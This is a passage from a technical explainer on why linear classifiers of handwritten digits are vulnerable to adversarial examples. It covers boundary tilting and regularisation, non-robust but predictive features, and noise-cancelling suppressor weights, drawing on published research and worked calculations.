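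With a weak penalty, the norm grows and the scores become large. An image with a score of 10 on the correct side has a loss of 0.00005, while one with a score of 10 on the wrong side has a loss of 10. The correctly classified images therefore have almost no influence, and training turns the boundary to reduce how far the few misclassified images are on the wrong side. The loss that support vector machines use behaves the same way at both extremes.

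### The 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation

To see whether this happens with real digits, Tanay and Griffin trained seven support vector machines on the 3s and 7s. They varied C, the penalty for each training error, from 0.00001 to 10 in powers of ten. A low C means strong regularisation.

The deviation angle rose from 4 degrees at the lowest C to 83 degrees at the highest (0.048 and 0.92 of a right angle), almost in proportion to the logarithm of C. The test error was lowest at C = 0.01. At 0.1 and above, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

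The weights changed with the angle. At the lowest C, they looked like the difference between the average digits. For C from 0.0001 to 0.01, they changed but kept broad areas of light and dark, and from 0.1 upwards they looked like random noise. The fraction of the weight vector's squared length that lies along the difference between the averages is cos²δ. At 0.92 of a right angle, this is only 1.6%, so the 3 and the 7 are a very small part of what those weights show.

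Tanay and Griffin also divided the other 783 directions into 27 groups of 29, ordered by how much the training images vary along them, and measured how much of the weight vector lay in each group. For C between 0.0001 and 0.01, the weight vector leaned mainly towards directions of high variance. At C = 0.01, the most accurate setting, the amount of weight in each group closely followed the spread of the images in that group. At higher values of C, the low-variance directions made up more of the weight vector, as the theory predicts. In photographs and scanned digits, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so most of the variation between images is in broad areas of light and dark. The low-variance directions are mostly fine speckle, so a weight vector that leans towards them looks like noise.

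Training on the raw pixels used directions of low variance, but directions with no variance received no weight at any setting. The training images are all identical along such a direction, so tilting the boundary towards it can't correct an error. This limits what one can conclude from the deliberately tilted logistic regression, whose extra weight was in a direction of this kind.

Tanay and Griffin later repeated the experiment on all 45 pairs of digits, with 3,000 training images per digit and 81 levels of regularisation, and found the same conflict. Weak regularisation gave the lowest training error, strong regularisation gave the greatest average distance, and the test error was lowest in between. How far the boundary tilted depended on how hard the digits were to separate. They suggested comparing 7s and 9s, a hard pair, with 0s and 1s, an easy one.

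### When rescaling defeats regularisation

These results are all for raw pixel values. Researchers often rescale their data before training, and Tanay and Griffin found that L2 regularisation then no longer prevents the tilt. They tried two standard rescaling methods on the 3s and 7s, choosing the C that gave the lowest error for each. Pixelwise normalisation rescales each pixel so that all pixels vary by the same amount. Whitening rescales the data along the directions found by principal component analysis, so that all of these directions vary by the same amount.

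Both methods slightly reduced the test error, to 1.2% with normalisation and 1.5% with whitening. But the deviation angles were 0.95 and 1.00 of a right angle, larger than for any of the seven machines trained on raw pixels. A few pixels dominated the weights, at the edge of the image after normalisation and in the top right corner after whitening. Altering pixels that were not part of a digit could therefore change its class.

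This happens because rescaling changes the units of the weights. Suppose the images have a standard deviation of σ along some direction. Rescaling divides their values by σ, so a weight of v on the rescaled value is the same as a weight of v/σ on the original one. The L2 penalty depends only on v. For the same penalty, a direction with σ = 0.001 can therefore have a weight on its original values 1,000 times as large as a direction with σ = 1. Rescaling thus weakens the penalty on low-variance directions, where it would otherwise keep the weights small.

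Whitening took this to an extreme. Rounding errors had left slight variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. A perturbation of size about 10⁻¹⁸, far too small for any image file to record, was enough to fool the classifier. Both random and deliberate changes could disrupt the model, yet it still classified ordinary digits accurately. Tanay and Griffin noted that setting a minimum variance, below which a direction is not rescaled, can prevent this particular failure.

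The whitening result is partly a numerical accident, but the normalisation result is harder to dismiss. Normalising inputs is routine, and someone who did it, tuned the regularisation carefully and checked the test error would have seen a small improvement and no sign of a problem. A penalty on the weights makes a classifier robust only if it measures size in the same units as the attacker's changes.

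### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin sorted adversarial examples by what a classifier gains from its tilt. Type 0 examples affect the nearest centroid classifier, which has no tilt. Type 1 examples affect classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate linear classifier. These classifiers are easier to fool than the nearest centroid classifier, but the tilt can make them more accurate. Type 2 examples affect classifiers that tilt further than the most accurate one. For each of these, some less tilted linear classifier is at least as accurate, so the extra vulnerability brings no benefit.

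In the experiment with seven levels of regularisation, they assigned the machine with the lowest value of C to type 0, the next three to type 1, and the three overfitted machines to type 2. They regarded the perturbations of types 0 and 1 as interpretable. These perturbations show the best patterns that a linear model can use, even if people use other patterns to recognise the digits. They considered type 2 perturbations largely meaningless and suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also of this type. That suggestion remains open, and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) lists the relation between adversarial directions and overfitting as a question for future work.

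The original logistic regression's perturbation would be meaningless in this sense only if the classifier were type 2. The classifier's error rate of 1.6% was probably close to the best that a linear classifier can do on raw pixels, since Tanay and Griffin called 1.5% a slight improvement on their own best result. An overfitted classifier would usually do worse, which suggests that this one was type 1. The evidence isn't strong, because a useless tilt along a low-variance direction hardly affects the error rate. Tanay and Griffin thought that the classifier's weights resembled the difference between the average digits.

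The line between types 1 and 2 is also less clear than it seems. The classifier trained on normalised pixels had a deviation angle of 0.95 of a right angle and weights that did not look like a 3 and a 7, and Tanay and Griffin treated its adversarial examples as type 2. Yet its 1.2% error rate was lower than that of any machine trained on raw pixels, so by definition those examples are type 1 unless a less tilted classifier can match that rate. The difference between 1.2% and 1.5% is about six of the 2,038 test images, so it could be luck, or some of the odd-looking tilt may be useful.

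### How much of the vulnerability is overfitting?

Later theoretical work supports the idea that fitting noise can make an accurate linear model fragile. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, in cases where a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. They proved that, as the training set grows, the error on ordinary inputs can shrink to zero while the error under attack grows without limit. If the attacker can change an input by an L2 norm of up to α, the error under attack is at least

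α²‖w‖² + ordinary error

and at most twice that. Fitting the noise adds weight in many low-variance directions. This barely affects ordinary predictions but makes ‖w‖ large, which is much the same mechanism as boundary tilting. Without noise in the training data, the fitted model stays robust.

Hao and Zhang also proved that, under some further conditions, no strength of L2 penalty makes both errors small. Tanay and Griffin were more hopeful, arguing that proper regularisation removes the worst adversarial examples. However, Hao and Zhang's theory is for models with a far higher ratio of inputs to training examples than the digit classifier has. Fitting noise also isn't always harmful. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that if the perturbations are moderate, linear classifiers trained on adversarially perturbed inputs can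 fit noisy data and still be nearly as accurate and robust as possible.

MNIST does contain some mislabelled digits. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found some in *How benign is benign overfitting?* by inspecting the training images that robustly trained networks got wrong. They showed that fitting wrong labels makes networks easier to fool, but that removing those labels is not enough to make a network robust.

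In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved that any classifier that perfectly fits randomly mislabelled data must be vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs, given enough training images. By their rough estimate, MNIST at ε = 0.2 would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ images, yet experiments show the effect with 50,000. They concluded that the kind of model and the way it is trained must make the vulnerability worse. Linear classifiers suggest one way this could happen. A more flexible model could fit a single mislabelled image without changing its predictions around it, but a linear classifier has to move its whole boundary, which can bring the boundary closer to thousands of other images.

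The digit experiments show that overfitting does not fully explain the tilt. The support vector machine with the lowest test error, at C = 0.01, was already well tilted. Across the range of C, the angle grew almost steadily from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle. Since C = 0.01 is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, its angle was probably near 0.48 of a right angle, or about 44 degrees. At that angle the average distance to the boundary is 72% of the maximum, and only about half of the weight vector's squared length lies along the difference between the averages. This classifier was not overfitted by the usual standard, since both more and less regularisation increased the error on new images.

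The untilted boundary is not very robust either. Fawzi and colleagues chose the regularisation for their 4s and 5s by cross-validation, testing each setting on images held out from training, but the average distance from an image to their linear boundary was still only 0.08. Removing all the tilt would have less than doubled that distance. A support vector machine with a curved boundary reached 0.32 and misclassified only 0.5% of the test digits. Most of the gap therefore exists because the linear boundary is flat.

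They found a similar pattern in photographs of aeroplanes and cars. The linear boundary was 0.04 from the images on average, and half the distance between the class averages was 0.06, although the nearest photograph of the other class was typically 0.39 away. In these two tasks, the boundary's inability to bend explains more of the weakness than its tilt does, though tilt can become the larger factor when regularisation is weak or when someone has rescaled the pixels.

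Low-variance directions still matter when two linear classifiers are equally well aligned with the true rule. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) compares such classifiers that differ in where the rest of their weight lies. When that weight is in low-variance directions, the scores are typically smaller, but an attack of a given L2 norm can shift them just as far.

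The tilt at C = 0.01 differs from the tilt in the artificial images, where the boundary turned to fit noise and the extra weights were useless on new images. On the real digits, the first 40 degrees or so of tilt made the classifier more accurate on new handwriting. The patterns that training added to the difference between the averages must therefore contain some real information about 3s and 7s, even though using them brought the boundary closer to the images.

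## The third explanation: evidence that is predictive but fragile

A pattern can carry real information about the class and still make a classifier easier to fool, as the useful part of the tilt did for the 3s and 7s. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples to such patterns. They argued that ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier comes to depend on any signal that predicts the label, whether or not people can make sense of it. Training doesn't favor ears and tails over another pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. If that other pattern is faint, an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image. The change may look meaningless because people don't use the pattern.

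This explanation is less hopeful than overfitting, which regularisation can reduce. A fragile pattern that also holds in new images is not noise, so someone who tunes a classifier for test accuracy will tend to keep it.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. Examples include the brightness of one pixel, a weighted sum of all the pixels, and a measure of how furry an animal looks. They shift and scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The label y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other.

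A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the data. When the two classes are equally common, this average is the correlation between the feature and the label. It is 0 for a feature that says nothing about the class by itself and 1 for a feature that determines it. A feature with a negative correlation becomes useful if one reverses its sign.

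A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over every perturbation δ that the attacker may use on the image x. This is the correlation that remains after the attacker has made the most damaging change to each image. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition for every γ, including γ = 0. On average, then, an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

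A single pixel shows how the definitions work. Its correlation with the label is half the difference between its averages in the two classes, divided by its standard deviation. An attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can reduce that correlation by ε divided by the same standard deviation. The pixel is therefore robustly useful only if its class averages differ by more than 2ε. A pixel that averages 0.6 in the 3s and 0.2 in the 7s is useful. It is robust at ε = 0.1 but non-robust at ε = 0.25, because the difference of 0.4 is less than 0.5.

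Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the attacker's limit as well as on the data. It doesn't depend on whether people can recognise the feature, because the formulas don't include that. In Fawzi and colleagues' artificial images of lines, overall brightness was perfectly predictive and very fragile, yet anyone could understand it once it was pointed out.

For training, Ilyas and colleagues treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features plus a bias, and use the simplest possible loss:

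−E[y · (b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …)]

Each feature lowers this loss in proportion to its correlation with the label. The loss doesn't depend on what an attacker could do, so a robust feature and a fragile one with the same correlation lower it equally.

### Many weak inputs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a small statistical model in which fragile evidence is the best evidence available. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 inputs. One strong input equals y with probability p, for instance 95%, and otherwise equals −y. Each of the d weak inputs is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

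Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of one weak input matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak inputs and ignores the strong one makes far fewer mistakes than one that relies on the strong input.

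If an attacker shifts each weak input by 2η, or 0.06, against the label, the mean changes from 0.03y to −0.03y and the accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The shift is only 6% of each input's standard deviation, so it would be hard to notice in any one input. The same shift leaves the sign of the strong input unchanged. In terms of the definitions, the attack changes the weak inputs' average from a correlation of 0.95 with the label to −0.95, while the strong input's correlation falls only from 0.90 to 0.84.

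The perturbation in this model is a uniform shift, but it can easily be made to look like static. If half the weak inputs, chosen at random, had a mean of −ηy instead of ηy, a classifier could subtract them instead of adding them and be just as accurate. The attack would then raise some inputs and lower others in no visible order, though each change would still add a little real evidence for the wrong class.

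The model also produces this fragility with hardly any tilt. On the weak inputs, the averaging classifier's weight vector points straight along the difference between the class averages, as the nearest centroid classifier's does. With the strong input included, the deviation angle is about 17 degrees. The classifier also hasn't fitted any noise, because its weights don't depend on a particular training set.

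### When more inputs make attacks easier

The accuracy of the averaging classifier depends only on η√d. Keeping the accuracy at 99.87% requires η = 3/√d, so the shift that reverses the evidence is 6/√d. The attacker has to move each weak input by 0.6 when there are 100 of them, by 0.06 when there are 10,000, and by 0.006 when there are a million. The L2 norm of the whole perturbation is 6 in every case, because the smaller shifts are applied to more inputs.

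Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small changes therefore holds here, despite Tanay and Griffin's objection that the score grows as fast as the shift. As d rises with accuracy held fixed, each input carries less evidence, so a smaller change can cancel it. This works only because the inputs are independent, so their noise averages out. If the 10,000 inputs were copies of one weak input, their average would be as noisy as the original, and the classifier would be right 51.2% of the time. To reach 99.87% accuracy, the copied input would need η = 3, and the attacker would have to shift every copy by 6, however many copies there were.

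Even a slight correlation between the inputs limits the effect. If the noise in any two weak inputs has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the average over all the inputs cannot fall below 0.01, however many there are. For 99.87% accuracy, η must then be at least 0.3 and the damaging shift at least 0.6, which is ten times the shift for 10,000 independent inputs.

This explains why enlarging the 3s and 7s by interpolation made them no easier to attack. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are also partly redundant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that pixels become more correlated as resolution rises, and that a sharper picture ought to make classification easier.

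The matter is less clear for deep networks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, changing the number of pixels but not the subject. Across many types of network, including some built to be robust, attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. Yet the region of image space that each class occupies shrank exponentially as the resolution rose, which undermines the usual geometric proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. The researchers left open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the networks.

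Handwritten digits match the model only loosely. Strokes are several pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together, and 784 pixels provide far fewer than 784 independent pieces of evidence. Some pixels are also much better evidence than the model's weak inputs. Still, when Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 5s and 7s, the classifier gave weight even to pixels that were hardly correlated with the label.

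### A limit on accuracy and robustness together

In the averaging example, one might hope to find a better classifier that is both accurate and hard to fool. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none exists for their data. If a classifier has an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on ordinary examples, its accuracy against an attacker who can shift each input by 2η is at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 99.9% accurate is at most 1.9% accurate under attack. The theorem applies to every classifier, linear or not.

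The proof compares two kinds of example. In the first, which is unattacked, the label is 1 but the strong input is −1, as happens 5% of the time, and the weak inputs have a mean of 0.03. In the second, the label is −1 and the strong input is −1 as usual, but an attacker has added 0.06 to each weak input, which moves their mean from −0.03 to 0.03. The inputs have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so a classifier cannot tell them apart, even though their correct labels differ.

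A classifier with 99% accuracy gets 1% of ordinary examples wrong. Suppose all of its mistakes are on the 5% of examples with a misleading strong input, so it gets a fifth of those wrong. It gives the same answers to the matching attacked examples, where four fifths of the answers are wrong and a fifth are right. These matching examples make up 95% of all attacked examples, so the classifier gets 95% × 1/5, or 19%, of attacked examples right. It would get fewer right if it made some of its mistakes on other ordinary examples.

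More training data cannot help, because the proof relies on the distributions and not on any sample from them. Someone with unlimited data could work out the best possible classifier, which multiplies the strong input by 2.94 and each weak input by 0.06, then adds the results. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, it correctly classifies 99.95% of ordinary examples but only 0.6% under attack. Boundary tilting by overfitting differs mainly in that the extra weights come from accidents of the training set.

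A classifier can be much more accurate under attack if it is allowed to make more errors when there is no attack. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without the attack, and 95% is the most the bound allows under attack when δ is 0.05.

A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues describes which of these classifiers training produces. It covers a linear support vector machine that minimises its loss over the whole distribution, with a weight vector of length 1, η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on ordinary examples and less than 1% against shifts of 2η. Adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the most damaging version of each example, gives an accuracy of p both on ordinary examples and against shifts of any size ε below 1.

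The weak inputs are interchangeable, so ordinary training gives them all the same weight and only has to divide the total between the strong input and the combined weak ones. With η = 4/√d, the combined weak inputs indicate the wrong class about 0.003% of the time, compared with at least 2.5% for the strong input, so they get most of the weight. Under adversarial training, each unit of weight on a weak input moves the score η in the right direction on average, but lets the attacker move it at least 2η in the wrong direction, so training sets all of these weights to zero. The researchers note that the argument can be adapted to logistic regression.

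In this model, two classifiers trained on separate samples would both depend on the weak inputs, so the same perturbation would fool both. If each had instead overfitted to the noise in its own training set, they would have less in common. Tsipras and colleagues offer this shared dependence on weak inputs as a possible reason why adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another.

These theorems are about invented data in which the robust evidence is right only 95% of the time. The robust evidence seems to be much better for handwritten digits. The same team trained convolutional networks, a type of deep network for images, on all ten digits. After ordinary training, the network was 99.31% accurate but got every image wrong under an L∞ attack at ε = 0.3. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack to 89.92% and lowered its ordinary accuracy only to 97.37%. At ε = 0.1,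 ordinary accuracy did not fall. A linear classifier cannot use all the evidence that a network can, so it may lose more ordinary accuracy.

Accuracy and robustness don't conflict along every direction either. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analysed linear classifiers on data with several blocks of features that differ in variance, importance to the task and exposure to attack. They found that adversarial training can protect some directions only by reducing accuracy, but can protect others without reducing it. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

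### Goh's linear features

The Tsipras model contains fragile features because its authors put them there. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for them in real photographs. Goh kept to linear features, which one can write as

f(x) = a·x / s(a)

where a is a list of weights, s(a) is the standard deviation of a·x over the data, and the images have been shifted to have an average of zero. The attacker can add at most ε‖a‖∗ to a·x in either direction. The symbol ‖a‖∗ stands for the dual norm, which is the L1 norm of the weights for an L∞ attack and their L2 norm for an L2 attack. The robust usefulness of the feature is therefore

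correlation with the label − ε × ‖a‖∗ / s(a)

The first term depends on the data and the labels, and the second depends on the data and the attacker. For an L2 attack, the norm ratio is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the images along the direction a. A low-variance direction is therefore a fragile feature, however well it predicts the label. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, no linear feature can be robustly useful if the images' standard deviation along it is smaller than ε.

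The formula also connects fragile features to the distance from images to a boundary. If one treats a whole linear classifier as a single feature and multiplies its robust usefulness by s(a)/‖a‖, the result for an L2 attack and two equally common classes is

½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ cos δ − ε

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages and δ is the deviation angle. The first part is the average distance to the boundary in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*. A linear classifier is thus a robustly useful feature exactly when that average distance is greater than ε. The corresponding condition for an L∞ attack compares the average score on the correct side with ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Almost none of the scores of Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier were that large at ε = 0.25, so the classifier as a whole is almost certainly a useful, non-robust feature by this definition.

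Goh then turned to photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using as features the directions of the data's singular vectors, which principal component analysis finds. Goh plotted each direction's correlation with the label against its robustness to an L2 attack. Directions that captured fine detail were less useful and less robust than those that captured broad areas of light and dark. The corner of the plot where useful but fragile features would have appeared was empty.

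Combining directions produces such features, and Goh gave two ways to combine them. In one, which follows the Tsipras model, Goh took all the directions below a certain level of robustness, reversed the sign of those with a negative correlation, and added them up. Each direction was nearly useless alone, but the sum was useful and still fragile.

Suppose, to simplify, that there are 400 directions at right angles to one another, that the images vary equally and independently along each, and that each has a correlation of 0.03 with the label. Their sum has a correlation of 0.03 × √400, or 0.6. Its norm and standard deviation are both 20 times those of a single direction, so the norm ratio is unchanged. The sum is therefore 20 times as useful as a single direction and just as fragile. The third explanation requires a feature like this, whose fragile parts each carry a little information.

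Goh's other construction mixes one robust, useful direction with one fragile, useless direction. Suppose the images have a standard deviation of 1 along the useful direction and 0.01 along the useless one, and the two directions have correlations of 0.6 and 0 with the label. At ε = 0.1, the useful direction alone has a robust usefulness of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Adding ten parts of the useless direction to one part of the useful one hardly changes the correlation, because the images barely vary along the useless direction. But it raises the norm ratio from 1 to 10, so the robust usefulness falls to about −0.4.

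The mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although only its robust part is useful. Goh called this a flaw in the definition. Tanay and colleagues' deliberately tilted classifiers are real examples of such mixtures. The most tilted of them would also meet the definition, although its fragility comes from a pattern in the blank border that has nothing to do with 3s and 7s.

### What the definition leaves unsettled

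In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that their definition allows such mixtures, but said their experiments on deliberately mislabelled images show that mixtures are not the whole explanation. Networks trained on those images, they argued, could not have classified ordinary ones correctly if the perturbations had altered only useless directions. They also agreed that finding a more precise definition was an important problem, and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Some could still come from faults in a model, such as overfitting.

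Their answer is reasonable for the deep networks they tested, but it doesn't settle the case of the 3s and 7s. The definition applies to the logistic regression as a whole and cannot show which parts of its weight vector carry information. A weight vector full of weak but real evidence and one with a useless tilt can have the same correlation with the label and the same norm ratio, so measuring robust usefulness cannot decide between the second and third explanations. That would require testing whether the fragile part of the weights improves predictions on new digits.

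In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar test for deep networks. They trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights, and checked whether a perturbation made for one network also changed the outputs of the others. If it did, they concluded that it had altered features of the data; if not, they called it an adversarial bug. On photographs, many of the successful small perturbations were bugs, while larger ones mostly altered features of the data. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one best set of weights and reaches it from any starting point, so the test would require retraining it on different digits rather than from different starting weights.

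Other researchers have changed the definition. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, measure a feature by its accuracy as a classifier rather than by its correlation with the label. They call a feature useful if it beats guessing the more common label, and non-robust if its accuracy under attack is close to zero. This standard for non-robustness is stricter, because an attack can make a feature's average correlation negative and still leave many images correctly classified. The logistic regression, with 1% accuracy under attack, is non-robust by either standard. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), a feature is non-robust if a perturbation makes it correlate with another class, a difference that matters mainly when there are more than two classes.

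Tsilivis and Kempe also found some evidence that fragile features look meaningless. They studied kernel machines, which behave like extremely wide neural networks and whose predictions split exactly into a sum of features. On photographs of cars and aeroplanes, they found many features that were useful but not robust, and these looked random to people. The robust features were easier to interpret, and one seemed to respond to horizontal edges. However, keeping only the robust features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust, so a classifier's fragility does not depend only on which features it contains.

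Fragile features can also be closely tied to things people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that networks learn some features that respond to small, informative parts of an object, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can exploit these features even though they help make the animal recognisable. A digit classifier might similarly rely on the few pixels where the lower curve of a 3 begins.

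A feature's usefulness also depends on the task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness when networks learn from images without labels. This suggests that they may be shortcuts to particular labels rather than general properties of the objects, though they can still help a classifier tell trucks from frogs.

Another gap in the definition, which matters especially for linear classifiers, is that it measures each feature's usefulness by that feature's own correlation with the label. The uncorrelated direction in Goh's mixture was useless, but other uncorrelated directions can sometimes make a classifier more accurate by helping to remove noise from the features they are combined with.

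## The fourth explanation: weights cancel noise as well as detect signal

A classifier can gain accuracy from an input that carries no information about the class, if that input helps remove noise from another one. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Its weight can be large, and collecting more data doesn't eliminate that weight. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained how this misleads people who read a classifier's weights as a picture. They were writing for neuroscientists, who often train linear classifiers on brain recordings and assume that the sensors with large weights pick up the activity of interest. They warned that a surgeon who relied on a map of these weights might cut the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should have been cut.

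They described a weight vector as a filter. It extracts a signal from the data, and it need not look like that signal.

### Two pixels that share their noise

Suppose an image has only two pixels, whose values can be any number. The signal s is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and n is random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Pixel 1 alone predicts the class correctly only 54% of the time, because the noise is much larger than the signal. Pixel 2 alone is useless, because its values have the same distribution in both classes. But x₁ − x₂ is exactly s, so a linear classifier with the weights (1, −1) is always right. Haufe and colleagues used the same arrangement, with a heartbeat as the noise that two sensors share.

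Displayed as an image, these weights are one light pixel and one equally dark pixel. Brightness in pixel 1 is evidence for the first class. The weight on pixel 2 is there to subtract the noise from pixel 1, but the image makes it look as if brightness in pixel 2 were evidence for the second class.

Unlike the weights, the activation pattern shows that only pixel 1 contains the signal. The pattern is the covariance of each input with the model's output. The output here is s, which has covariance 1 with pixel 1 and 0 with pixel 2, so the pattern is (1, 0).

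An attacker needs the weights instead. An image of the first class has a score of 1. Lowering pixel 1 by slightly more than 0.5 and raising pixel 2 by the same amount makes the score negative and flips the answer. Each change is about a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, so it would be hard to notice. Half of the perturbation falls on a pixel that carries no information about the class.

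This fragility arises with only two inputs, so it doesn't depend on adding up many small changes. Overfitting doesn't cause it either, because the weights are correct for every image the formulas can produce. The difference x₁ − x₂ meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful feature, and it is non-robust when ε is above 0.5, although one of the two inputs is useless alone.

A suppressor can even receive the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages differ on one channel but not on a second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and its weight on the uninformative second channel is twice its weight on the first.

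### Noise cancelling as a useful tilt

The nearest centroid classifier for the two pixels has the weights (1, 0), because the class averages differ only on pixel 1. It is right 54% of the time. The perfect classifier has a deviation angle of 45 degrees, and its boundary is on average 0.71 from the images instead of 1. Here the tilt greatly improves accuracy and only modestly reduces the distance.

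The example also shows how a tilt can help. The two classes have the same average along any direction at right angles to the difference between their averages, so adding weight in such a direction can't move their average scores further apart. It can only change how the scores are distributed around those averages, usually by reducing their spread.

This applies to the 3s and 7s too. Tanay and Griffin's most accurate classifier gained accuracy from its tilt, even though no direction at right angles to the difference between the average digits is correlated with the label. Some of the improvement may have come from giving less weight to unreliable pixels, and some from subtracting noise that several pixels share.

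That tilt was mainly towards directions in which the digits vary a lot, as expected if it cancels noise. A suppressor has to vary along with the noise it cancels, as pixel 2 does. If it varied only slightly, it would need a very large weight, which regularisation discourages.

Handwriting has plenty of noise that affects many pixels at once. A thick pen puts extra ink along every stroke. Both 3s and 7s usually have a stroke across the top, so a pixel there may be of little use for telling the digits apart but a good indicator of the pen's thickness. A classifier could use that pixel to correct for the effect of thickness on the other pixels. The correction would appear in the perturbation as a light or dark spot that seems unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

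### The best weights for two normal distributions

The general rule follows from a standard calculation. Suppose that the 3s and the 7s are equally common and that each class follows a normal distribution, with averages μ₃ and μ₇ and the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix has a row and a column for every pixel. The variances of the pixels are on its diagonal, and the covariance of each pair of pixels is elsewhere. The probability density of a 3 is proportional to

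exp(−½ (x − μ₃)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ₃))

and that of a 7 is the same with μ₇ in place of μ₃. The log odds that an image is a 3 are the logarithm of the first density divided by the second. When one multiplies out the brackets, both densities contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels. What remains is

log odds = (μ₃ − μ₇)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

The best possible classifier is therefore linear, with the weight vector

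w = Σ⁻¹(μ₃ − μ₇)

Logistic regression fits a score of this form, so with unlimited data it would learn these weights. The nearest centroid classifier uses μ₃ − μ₇ without the inverse covariance. The two weight vectors point in the same direction if all pixels are uncorrelated and have the same variance, which is far from true of digit images.

The effect of Σ⁻¹ is easiest to see along the directions that principal component analysis finds. The weight along each direction is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. Suppose the averages differ by 10 along a direction with a variance of 100, and by 0.1 along a direction with a variance of 0.01. Both differences equal one standard deviation, so the two directions are equally good evidence, but their weights are 0.1 and 10. Under an L2 limit, nearly all of the best attack therefore goes along the second direction, where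 the class averages differ by only 0.1.

Multiplying the weights by the covariance reverses the calculation:

Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹(μ₃ − μ₇) = μ₃ − μ₇

This product is the activation pattern, apart from its scale. The two-pixel example requires the covariance of all the images together, because the noise within each class cancels completely and its covariance matrix has no inverse. When the within-class and overall matrices both have inverses, they give weights in the same direction. The rows of the overall matrix are (101, 100) and (100, 100), and those of its inverse are (1, −1) and (−1, 1.01). The difference between the class averages is (2, 0). Multiplying it by the inverse gives (2, −2), which is the filter (1, −1) apart from its scale, and multiplying (1, −1) by the covariance gives back (1, 0).

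### Why correlated pixels produce speckled weights

Neighbouring pixels in a digit tend to be light or dark together. Suppose two neighbours each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. On average, the 3s are brighter than the 7s by 0.30 on the first pixel and 0.25 on the second. The formula gives weights of 0.64 and −0.36. Because the second weight is negative, ink on that pixel counts as evidence for a 7, even though the pixel is brighter in 3s.

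This happens because the sum of the two pixels has a variance of 3.9, while their difference has a variance of 0.1. Dividing by the variance therefore magnifies the difference 39 times as much as the sum. As a result, a gap of 0.05 between the neighbours, too small to see in a picture of the class averages, determines the signs of the weights. If the 3s had been brighter by 0.275 on both pixels, both weights would have been 0.14.

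A longer row of pixels shows what happens to whole strokes. Let the correlation be 0.95 between neighbours, 0.95² between pixels two steps apart, and so on. If dᵢ is the difference between the class averages at pixel i, the weight of any pixel away from the ends of the row is

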